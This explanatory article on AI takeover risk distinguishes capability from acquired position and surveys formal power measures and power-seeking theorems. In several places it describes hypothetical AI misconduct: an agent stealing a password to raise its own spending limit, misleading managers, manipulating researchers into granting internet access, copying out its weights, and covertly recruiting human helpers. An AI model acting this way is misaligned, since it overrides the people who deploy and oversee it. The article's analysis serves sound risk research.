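# Capability and acquired position as two sources of AI takeover risk

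## What separates what an AI can do from what it holds?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems take control of the world from humanity. Researchers disagree about how likely it is and what would make it possible. Some look mainly to capability, which is how well a system can plan, persuade, write software or do research. Others look to acquired position, which is what the system already holds, such as passwords, money, the trust of the people who work with it, a place in the software that runs a power grid, or running copies of itself. A system can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a brilliant system on a disconnected computer has almost no position, while a mediocre one has a large position if it handles payroll, hospital supplies and air freight for half a country.

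### Capability

Capability is what an AI system could do if it had suitable tools, access and time. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report on loss of control for the research organisation Apollo Research, use the word in nearly the same way, to mean what a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and testers who know how to get its best performance. They add that the system's abilities may look very different under realistic conditions.

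Because the definition is conditional, a system that does poorly on a test may still have the competence the test was meant to measure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes this point about evaluation in general. A good result does not establish whether the system will change anything in the world. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) treats capability as technological potential, whose consequences depend on the organisations, infrastructures and markets around it.

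Capability also differs from propensity, the tendency to behave in one way rather than another. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3.5, a language model that usually refused requests for harmful text. The model was still able to write such text, and users who found the right trick could get it to do so.

### Acquired position

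Suppose a hospital chain hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The agent's position begins with access, such as a login to the suppliers' sites, an email account and a connection to the stock database. Each of these is an affordance, a resource or opportunity in its environment that lets a system affect the world. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a certain way. The agent may be able to open every contract but have no authority to sign one. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a social media site. A system may be technically able to read posts there but lack permission to publish any, or it may have permission to publish but no way to reach the site.

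Resources are mainly money and computing power. The hospital agent might control an annual budget and rent cloud servers to run its forecasts. Access sometimes brings resources. Stix and colleagues point out that a system that can create cloud accounts and manage their credentials could allocate servers to itself or raise its own privileges.

Trust is less tangible. After two years without a serious mistake, the pharmacists stop checking the agent's orders, and the purchasing director approves its recommendations without reading them. The agent has the same passwords as on its first day, but an order that would once have prompted a phone call now goes straight through.

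A system is integrated into infrastructure when other processes have come to depend on it. The warehouse plans its shifts around the agent's delivery schedule, the chain has closed its old ordering desk, and the wards would run short of dressings within days if somebody switched the agent off. An AI's running copies are also part of what it holds. If each of forty hospitals has its own instance, stopping one leaves thirty-nine running. Sharkey and colleagues want developers to track and secure every copy of a highly capable model. They also suggest that an advanced agent should have to ask a person before it goes on the internet, spends money, starts new instances of itself or runs code. These are roughly the ways in which an AI's position grows.

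The hospital agent's position so far is all granted, meaning that people gave it by deploying the system, paying for it or delegating to it. If the agent found an administrator's password in an old email and used it to raise its own spending limit, the new limit would be taken position, gained by its own action without authorisation. Persuasion is harder to classify. If the agent misled a manager into raising the limit, the manager would formally have granted it, and the change would look normal in an audit log.

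### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Ability and opportunity jointly fix what a system can do on a given day, and Sharkey and colleagues introduced three terms to describe how.

A system's absolute capabilities are all the behaviours it could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A trained chatbot is still absolutely capable of conversation when no computer is running it. Its contextual capabilities are the behaviours it could exhibit with the affordances it has now, so a system that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing. Reachable capabilities also include whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances from its current situation. In the paper's example, GPT-4 might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but could use a web browser to find a calculator and get the sum right.

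B(A) is the set of behaviours a system could exhibit with a set of affordances A, and A₀ is the set of affordances it has now.

- Contextual capabilities: B(A₀).
- Reachable capabilities: the union of B(A) over every A that the system could obtain starting from A₀.
- Absolute capabilities: the union of B(A) over every A whatever.

The contextual set therefore lies inside the reachable set, and the reachable set inside the absolute one. When a company connects a system to the internet, the contextual and reachable sets grow but the absolute set does not change. During training on a fixed body of text, a system's absolute capabilities may rise a great deal, but all it can do at the time is output predictions for the current batch of data. Sharkey and colleagues therefore call absolute capabilities and affordances orthogonal, meaning that either can change while the other stays fixed.

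Capability and position are connected through the reachable set, since what a system can obtain depends on how able it is. Suppose a dangerous system's only contact with the world is a terminal where researchers type to it. Its contextual capabilities are small. But if it is able enough, it may manipulate the researchers into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities are dangerously large. A weak system at the same terminal would have a reachable set hardly bigger than its contextual one. The case is a thought experiment, but it shows why a list of current permissions can understate the position a very capable system is about to have.

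For a related reason, Sharkey and colleagues qualify the claim that capability and affordances are independent. Expensive, highly capable systems attract thieves and are more likely to be able to copy themselves off a developer's servers, so capability and affordances may start to rise together once capability is high.

### Two inventories of a system's surroundings

Stix and colleagues focus on three factors in a system's surroundings: deployment context, affordances and permissions. They chose this focus because they found that experts disagree about which capabilities a system would need to escape human control, which smaller skills make up each capability, and at what level any of them becomes dangerous. People who deploy a system can change its surroundings without first settling these questions. Deployment context combines an environment with a use. For example, an AI system that transcribes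 archive documents for an army and one that helps the same army choose targets share an environment, but only the second has a high-stakes context.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, gives a parallel list of criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of whatever the system interacts with, such as an energy grid, a financial system or a cloud computing platform. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, so it corresponds to affordances. In the report's example, a system with access to cloud infrastructure might create new computing resources or copy out its own weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity.

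The similarity between the two lists is weak evidence that the scheme is right, because Stix belongs to the writing group of the 2026 report. The role of position in the argument did change between editions. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that loss of control requires capabilities that could undermine control and the use of those capabilities. The 2026 edition lists three factors: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment in which the system has or can gain the opportunity to cause harm.

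METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, draws a similar distinction using terms from criminal law. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts evidence about AI companies' internal agents into means, motive and opportunity, where opportunity concerns whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards. Terms vary across the field, so readers have to check whether a work uses a word for what an AI can do or for what it holds. For example, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, classes an agent's own components and design as affordances, and counts executing code or altering the agent's permissions as capabilities.

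Both inventories mainly describe what a deployer sets up. Neither has a separate heading for trust that builds over years or for the number of copies of the AI. Criticality records how much a process matters, not whether anyone else could still run it.

### Takeover potential and the point of no return

Takeover potential is how likely a system would be to succeed if it tried to take control from humanity, whether or not it ever tries. In symbols it is P(success | attempt), and for a single attempt the chance of a takeover is

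P(takeover) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

Propensity mostly affects the first factor, while capability and position both affect the second. The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to permit complete world domination.

Because potential is conditional, it can exist with no attempt and no visible harm. A bank clerk who works the night shift alone with the keys and the alarm code could empty the vault, but the accounts will balance for as long as he doesn't. Stix and colleagues call a comparable condition in AI "suspended loss of control". A system might be accumulating resources without having caused harm yet, or safeguards might be holding it back. They say the harm would need a trigger, either misalignment (goals that depart from what people intended) or an ordinary malfunction. They also warn that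 people in this situation may not know whether the loss of control is suspended, or what is suspending it. The absence of incidents is therefore evidence about attempts and triggers, but rather poor evidence about potential.

Irreversibility concerns what people could do afterwards. Bengio and colleagues build it into their definition of loss of control, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. That makes irreversibility a matter of degree. Stix and colleagues observe that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, by contrast, does not treat loss of control as necessarily permanent. They distinguish severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) from persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A regional blackout that engineers repair in a day, for example, is severe but not persistent.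 They plotted 12 scenarios from the literature on these two axes but used economic impact as a proxy for both, so we cannot learn much from the graph about how far severity and persistence diverge.

Control may also become unrecoverable well before any AI system visibly has it. Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, starts from the obvious sense of takeover, in which AI is firmly in political control of the world, gives people orders and monopolises violence. For anyone planning to prevent this, he argues, the date that counts is the point of no return, when people working to reduce the risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three ways in which that date could come first:

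- A superhuman system is still confined, nobody knows how to give such a system safe goals, and rival developers will soon release their own.
- Weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy, and they earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow development or to keep AI out of positions of power.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public reasoning so badly that governments and AI projects can no longer take the risk seriously.

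Only the first scenario needs a highly capable system, and that system holds almost nothing. In the second, position does nearly all the work.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that people may lose influence gradually over several years, in which case no single day is the point of no return. The date also depends on whose influence is being considered and what means they have. A government that can cut the electricity to a data centre reaches its point of no return later than a campaign group that can only lobby for a law.

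### Cases that blur the line

Computing power is a resource, so it is part of an AI's position, but more of it also makes the same model perform better. Bengio and colleagues describe inference-time scaling, in which developers let a model use more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The gains have been particularly large on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. Running extra copies of a model can also help. In Tree of Thought, an example Sharkey and colleagues give, one language model proposes several next steps towards a solution, another judges them, and the work continues from the most promising. An agent that rents ten times as many servers therefore improves its position and may also become able to solve problems it previously failed.

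One way to separate capability from position is to fix a budget of copies and computation. Capability is then what the system achieves within that budget, and anything it holds beyond the budget counts as position. But someone has to choose the budget, and a large one can make a fairly ordinary model look highly capable.

Know-how that a system picks up while working is harder to classify. Language models can learn from their input without changing their weights, and many systems also search a retrieval database of documents as they work. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and databases as parts of the system, so that adding a manual for hacking software to either may change the system's absolute capabilities. After two years, the hospital agent's notes record which supplier answers at night, which manager approves without reading, and which invoices the accounting software never flags.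 The notes make the agent better at its work, as any skill would, but they are also a file on the hospital's servers. The hospital can delete that file, and a fresh copy of the model would not have it.

A rough way to tell capability from position is to imagine copying only the AI's weights to an empty machine. The copy would keep a general skill at negotiation but lose any notes the AI had saved outside its weights, so those notes count as position. If the developer trains the next version of the model on them, the same knowledge becomes capability, because it is then stored in the weights and copied with them.

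## Can capability and position be measured apart from each other?

Copying an AI's weights to an empty machine separates its capability from its position but doesn't quantify either. Researchers have proposed formal measures of both. They measure capability by averaging one agent's results over many environments, and position by averaging how well a perfect agent would do from one situation over many goals.

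### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and distilled them into a general ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment. In their formal version an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be chess, a coin-guessing game or anything else whose rules a computer program could describe. The agent's score is

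Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit description. Universal intelligence is therefore an agent's expected reward over all environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

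Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score. It plays chess superbly, but chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well after each observation scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

Υ does not depend on the agent's position in the real world. Each environment sets the agent's starting point and possible actions, so a copy of the agent on a disconnected computer scores the same as a copy that runs a payroll. This fits the definition of capability as what a system could do if given suitable tools.

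Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K for every input. So Legg and Veness (2011) warn in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the definition isn't straightforward. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference machine, the notional computer whose program lengths define K. Legg and Hutter expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

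Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights are also awkward for assessing takeover risk, because complex environments such as governments, markets and data centres receive almost no weight. An agent could become far better at dealing with them and its Υ would hardly change.

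### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined a measure that does nearly the reverse. They work with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds made of states, with actions that move an agent from one state to another with fixed probabilities. A reward function R gives each state a number and stands for a goal. V*(s) is the most reward that any policy, or rule for choosing actions, could collect starting from state s, with later rewards shrunk by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The measure is

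POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent receives that reward just for being where it is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In words, POWER is how well a perfect player would do from a given state, averaged over many possible goals. The agent's own skill doesn't appear in the formula, so only its position counts.

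Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with n doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. The reward in each room is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that plays perfectly enters the best room and collects its reward forever, which is worth γ/(1 − γ) times that reward. This factor cancels with the one in the definition of POWER, so POWER is the average of the highest of n random numbers. The chance that all n of them fall below x is xⁿ, so that average is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

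A corridor with one exit therefore has a POWER of 0.50, one with two exits 0.67, and one with three exits 0.75. Each extra exit adds less than the one before it. The second adds 0.17 and the tenth less than 0.01. A permanently shut-down system is in the same situation as an agent with one exit, so its POWER is also 0.50.

These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If all the reward lies in the shutdown state, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. A perfect player also won't always move towards higher POWER. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 0.67, yet north-east is the better move for two thirds of reward functions because north is usually a detour.

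### Agents that do not play perfectly

If POWER assumes the best possible policy for each goal, an ordinary lottery buyer has the power to win, because the best possible policy is to choose the winning ticket. That would be a strange conclusion, so Turner and colleagues define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each goal.

In their example an agent can go left or right from a starting state. On the left, half the available actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right there are three end states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10), so an agent that has to find them by trial and error almost certainly never will. With uniform rewards, the n/(n + 1) rule gives these values:

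| What the agent knows | At the start | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The fully informed agent is better off on the right and the partly informed one on the left, so we can't always say which of two positions is better without saying which agent holds them. For instance, if a system can't work out the commands for a power grid's control software, a login to that software may be less useful to it than a shopping account.

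Takeover potential is a special case of this second version. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to every state in which an AI has lasting control of the world and 0 to all others. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of the AI's present state approaches the probability that a perfect player would gain control from there. If we replace perfect play with the AI's own policy, we get the probability that this AI would succeed if it tried, which is close to what the political theorist Peter Morriss calls ableness. Nobody has a model of the world good enough to calculate this probability, but the definition represents capability by the AI's policy and position by its present state.

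### Empowerment and human power

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed a measure with no goals in it in 2005. They called it empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes it as the influence an agent has over its future. Formally it is a channel capacity, the largest amount of information that the agent's actions A could carry to a future state S′:

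Empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′),

where I is mutual information in bits and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In the corridor it comes to log₂ n, so one door gives 0 bits, two doors give 1 bit and four give 2 bits. Like POWER, it is a property of the situation, since the maximum is over every possible way of acting and not just the ways the agent would think of.

Measuring empowerment still requires choosing which parts of the future count. In an example from *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), an agent's sensors record only its location, so its empowerment covers only its influence over where it will be. Someone also has to choose how many steps ahead to look. Turner and colleagues built a small world in which empowerment keeps changing depending on whether that number is odd or even.

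Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, brought goals back in. They want AI systems to protect and increase the power of the people around them, and they score a person's power as

W(s) = log₂ Σ V(s, g)^ζ, summed over possible goals g.

V(s, g) is the probability that the person would reach goal g if they pursued it. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable outcomes count for more. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power, so two such goals give 1 bit. If ζ is 2, four goals that the person could each reach with probability 1/2 give 0 bits, because log₂(4 × (1/2)²) = log₂ 1 = 0.

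Heitzig and Potham calculate V for a person with habits, limited reasoning and possibly wrong beliefs about what others will do. Teaching someone to read a map can therefore raise W, just as building a road can. They chose this approach because they want AI systems to have a reason to improve human thinking as well as human circumstances. W thus measures the combined effect of ability and position, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them a person lacks.

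*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares a closely related version of this metric with empowerment and shows that the two can differ widely. A control panel with thousands of switches that only change the colour of the lights offers high empowerment, while a panel with a few buttons might let its user reach every goal they could have. In simulations of random one-step environments, the scores were correlated but picked the same best state only about as often as a coin flip would. These environments were very simple, so the figure may not carry over to real systems, but it is a reason not to substitute one measure of position for another.

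### Why potential has no capability share

Suppose takeover potential is capability multiplied by position, with each scored from 0 to 1. Then there is no unique share of a system's potential that is due to its capability, just as it makes no sense to ask how many of the 20 square metres in a rectangle 4 metres wide and 5 metres high are due to its width.

Comparing many systems statistically doesn't settle the matter, for a reason the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained in 1974. He had been arguing against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who attributed a difference in average IQ between Black and white people to genes. Lewontin then turned to the general problem of inferring causes from an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a population among its sources. According to *Diversity and its causes*, he pointed out that the division between genes and environment depends on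 which genotypes and environments are in the population sampled. The same genes, with the same effects, can account for most of the variation in one population and little of it in another.

The same goes for AI systems. If a company gives five different models identical permissions, all the variation in takeover potential among them is due to capability. If it gives five copies of one model different permissions, all the variation is due to position, even though the two factors combine in the same way in both cases. A claim that capability explains 80% of the variation in takeover potential would therefore apply only to the systems in the sample and would not show how much capability matters in general.

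A change in potential is also hard to divide between capability and position when both change. Suppose both start at 0.2, so that potential, their product, is 0.04. Raising either one alone to 0.8 adds 0.12. Raising both adds 0.60, which is 0.36 more than the two separate gains combined. An analyst could split that 0.36 equally between capability and position, but only as an accounting convention.

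We can, however, ask how much potential would change if one factor changed and the other stayed at a given level. Raising capability from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.12 to potential when position is 0.2, and 0.48 when position is 0.8. A hospital about to install a better model in its purchasing agent can ask what the new model could do with the existing logins. If it is about to add a login, it can ask what the existing model could do with it. Testers could study the first question by running two models with the same permissions, and the second by running one model with two sets of permissions, as long as they stop the systems from acquiring anything more during the test.

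This method doesn't depend on multiplication. Economists' production functions and models of contests offer other rules. A simple product doesn't describe the left-and-right example, because learning the two rare actions raises the value of being on the right by half but does nothing for an agent on the left.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Turner and colleagues wanted to use POWER to predict behaviour. They proved that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. "Most" here means most ways of shuffling a set of rewards among states. For example, if an agent can end up in any of three rooms or in a shutdown state, and the four rewards are all different, only a quarter of the shuffles put the highest reward on shutdown. They therefore conjectured that optimal agents that care about the distant future would tend to accumulate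 resources at the expense of others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support fears of catastrophe. He separates three claims that writers on the subject often treat as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, that the agent will pursue power, and that it will pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

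He also objects to counting shuffled rewards. An agent acts on the values it has, so one that values shutdown most will shut itself down, no matter how many shuffles of its values would have led it to do something else. To learn anything about real systems from the count, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each set of values.

His example replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent can only do harmless things, such as count sheep, and which it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would behave that way, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

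Most of these objections concern whether an AI would attempt a takeover. Takeover potential assumes an attempt, so they don't rule out POWER as a measure of position. But Dreamland is also a problem for the measure itself. With uniform rewards, a thousand places to count sheep would be worth about 0.999, even though an agent there couldn't affect anyone. A useful measure of position for takeover risk would have to give weight to goals that require influence over people.

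In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. He found some biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and choices that preserve the agent's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found a tendency to preserve options, but doubts that it favours disempowering people, since that could reduce the agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar point, that an AI might want power but not enough to destroy humanity for it. They compare such an AI to a state that seeks power but still cares a little about people in other countries.

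Turner and colleagues had conceded part of this. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they added that this may be hard. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later extended the results beyond optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures whose choices someone can redirect by changing a parameter, such as the reward. This answers the complaint that real systems aren't optimal, but the argument still relies on counting possible parameter settings, so Thorstad's question about which values training produces remains open.

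Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But he doubts that we can predict much from it, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't say which of its options gives it more power. He does think, though, that the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the probability that an AI attempts a takeover may depend on its takeover potential, and a change in its position could affect both.

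## Does superior intelligence turn into real-world power by itself?

A very able AI system that attempted a takeover from a single chat window would begin with almost no position. Some writers think its ability alone would be enough to succeed. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, they think its reachable capabilities include control of the world, even if all it can do today is type. Critics of this view think power depends mostly on things that thinking alone can't produce, such as legal authority, allies, laboratories and time.

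### The argument that intelligence is enough

AISafety.info's introductory article *AI can win a conflict against us* argues that a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than any person at making decisions, could defeat people for reasons similar to those that give people power over chimpanzees. People have that power because they are smarter, where intelligence covers every trait that goes into making effective decisions, not just skill at puzzles. According to the article, if all the world's chimpanzees banded together against an equal number of people, the people would still win despite being physically weaker.

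Sceptics often ask how exactly a superintelligent AI would win. The article answers with a comparison to chess. Magnus Carlsen's opponents can't reliably predict the moves he will use to beat them, because if they could, they would play as well as he does. But they can safely predict that his moves will be better than theirs. The comparison only works where there are enough possible strategies for a better player to find some that the opponent has missed. At noughts and crosses, a careful child could always draw with Carlsen. The argument therefore depends on the real world being more like chess, and AISafety.info considers it easily complex enough.

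In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the general advantage of superior intelligence into six "cognitive superpowers": improving AI systems, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system that excelled only at improving AI could use that skill to develop the other five. A confined system might use social manipulation to get online and then hack other computers.

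In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a system could start with only an internet connection and gain money, helpers and technology. Money comes first because the system could earn or steal it online. It could then pay people to do physical work, and they needn't know who employs them. With enough helpers, it could develop technology that people don't have and eventually stop needing the helpers.

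Each of these steps turns capability into position, and each depends on the one before. If a system had a 70% chance at each of the three steps, it would complete them all only 34% of the time (0.7³). If it had three independent ways of attempting each step, each with a 70% chance, its chance of passing a step would be 97% (1 − 0.3³), and its chance of passing all three would be 92%. The 92% figure assumes that a failed try doesn't alert anyone. Much of the disagreement about such scenarios is about that assumption, because a system with a weak position can't recover from many failures that people notice.

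The argument is also true by definition if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals. Stalin would then be one of the most intelligent people who ever lived, because he achieved so much of what he wanted. Very few people who worry about superintelligence use the word this way. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids the problem by giving every agent the same start, whereas Stalin's results came from circumstances that no one else faced. The question to test is whether a system that does better from an equal start would also win from a much worse one.

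### Culture, authority and trust

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" means existential risk), doubts that the history of our species supports the comparison with chimpanzees. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in present-day America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them. People are powerful largely because they share and accumulate discoveries. For most of our species' history, people with brains much like ours had few of the powers we now associate with being human.

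If Grace is right, an AI somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to match what a whole society can do. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, working on it. To use society's existing technology, an AI would have to get access the way people do, by being employed, paid or listened to, and people may choose not to grant those things. The AI's owner would probably keep any money it earned.

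Political power depends even more on other people. A president can send an army abroad because millions of citizens regard the office as legitimate and the generals obey whoever holds it. Ten more IQ points would add little to that power, and losing an election would remove most of it. Technical brilliance doesn't bring comparable power. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and lies in an unmarked grave, although engineers like him helped Britain build an empire.

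People would also not fully trust an AI at first. Grace points out that employers can't check an AI's values or be sure how it will behave in a given case, so they may prefer people with simpler tools, even if the work is slightly worse.

oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, replies that powerful people do make use of extreme intelligence, because they hire the physicists. This is true, but a leader who hires physicists is using position to buy capability, and an AI with no position would have to make the opposite exchange. A better reply is that authority has to come from somewhere. Presidents weren't born in office, and most of them got there by persuading people and building alliances. Those are skills, and an AI might have them. So the importance of authority doesn't show that ability is unimportant, though it does suggest that skill in politics matters more for takeover than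 skill in mathematics.

Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge and at coordinating with each other, which weakens her objection. If she is right, a version of the chimpanzee argument still holds. A large population of AI systems that pool what they learn might have roughly the same advantage over humanity that humanity has over chimpanzees, even if no single system could do much alone.

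In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide intelligence into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Power in this sense is roughly what a system gets from its capability and position together. They argue that this division rebuts the idea that human labour will be superfluous in a world with superintelligent AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

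Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long causal chain between an increase in AI capability and its effect on society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to change. These stages can be very slow. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. These obstacles lie outside the AI, so it couldn't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

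How reassuring this is depends on what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so part of their claim is a recommendation. A company that gives an agent every permission it requests has removed some of those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people can control AI systems without first giving them the right goals, and that doing so requires no scientific breakthrough. The slow spread of new technology mostly slows granted position. It does less to slow taken position, since a system that steals a password doesn't have to wait for an organization to approve its access.

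### Marginal returns to intelligence

How much intelligence helps may depend on the task. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, borrows an idea from economics to explain this. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it has run out of planes, more pilots are of little use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests asking the same question about "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. He lists five things that may become the limiting factor when intelligence is plentiful:

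- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from people, such as the rules for clinical trials, the habits of the public and the behaviour of governments.
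- Physical laws. For example, nothing can travel faster than light.

A simple formula shows the effect of the first factor. Suppose a project needs H years of thinking and W years of waiting for experiments, and that an AI thinks s times as fast as the people it replaces. If thinking and waiting can't overlap, the project takes

T = W + H/s.

Suppose a project takes people ten years, with six spent thinking and four spent waiting. An AI that thinks ten times as fast would need 4.6 years, and one that thinks a hundred times as fast would need 4.06. The first tenfold increase in speed saves 5.4 years, and the second saves about half a year. Faster thinking can't bring the total below four years because it doesn't shorten the waiting.

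But Amodei doesn't think the waiting time is fixed. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, which would reduce W. He also thinks a lack of ideas often holds biologists back more than a lack of experiments. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but it took them another 25 years to realise it could be used to edit genes. He guesses that with many more talented researchers, discoveries of this importance could come at least ten times as often. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

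Amodei wrote the list for AI that people have succeeded in making safe, and one of the factors works differently in a takeover. He says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get results faster. A hostile AI might be willing to, so laws would constrain it only as far as people enforced them. The other four factors apply whatever the AI's goals are, and they most limit plans that need new biology or new machinery. A plan based on hacking and persuasion involves much less waiting, so the returns to intelligence could be higher for that kind of plan.

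Grace also considers headroom, the room for improvement above human performance. Noughts and crosses has none, and fork design has little, because people already get nearly all the value a fork can offer. She expects more headroom in contests, where the value of a performance depends on whether it beats the opponent's. Takeover is a contest, so a limit on how well anyone can forecast the economy, for instance, wouldn't by itself protect people from a system that forecasts it slightly better than they do.

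François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI can do, suspects that intelligence has an upper limit. According to the newsletter Noahpinion, he conjectures that intelligence is a conversion ratio with a best possible value. On this view, raising intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, because at some point further work hardly matters. Chollet grants that individual people haven't reached the limit. His conjecture doesn't settle how far above people the limit lies, which is the question that matters most for takeover.

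### Ability and success among people

The cleverest people don't seem to hold most of the power, which suggests that intelligence doesn't bring power by itself. Grace estimates very roughly that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is a real advantage but not a commanding one. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

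Sweden offers better evidence, because its army used to test nearly all young men and researchers can match the scores with later careers. Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol did this for 59,000 men in a 2023 study. Ability and wages rose together over most of the range. But above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, a level that roughly one man in six reaches. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. The researchers had expected a plateau because they thought family background and early advantages would matter more than ability among top earners.

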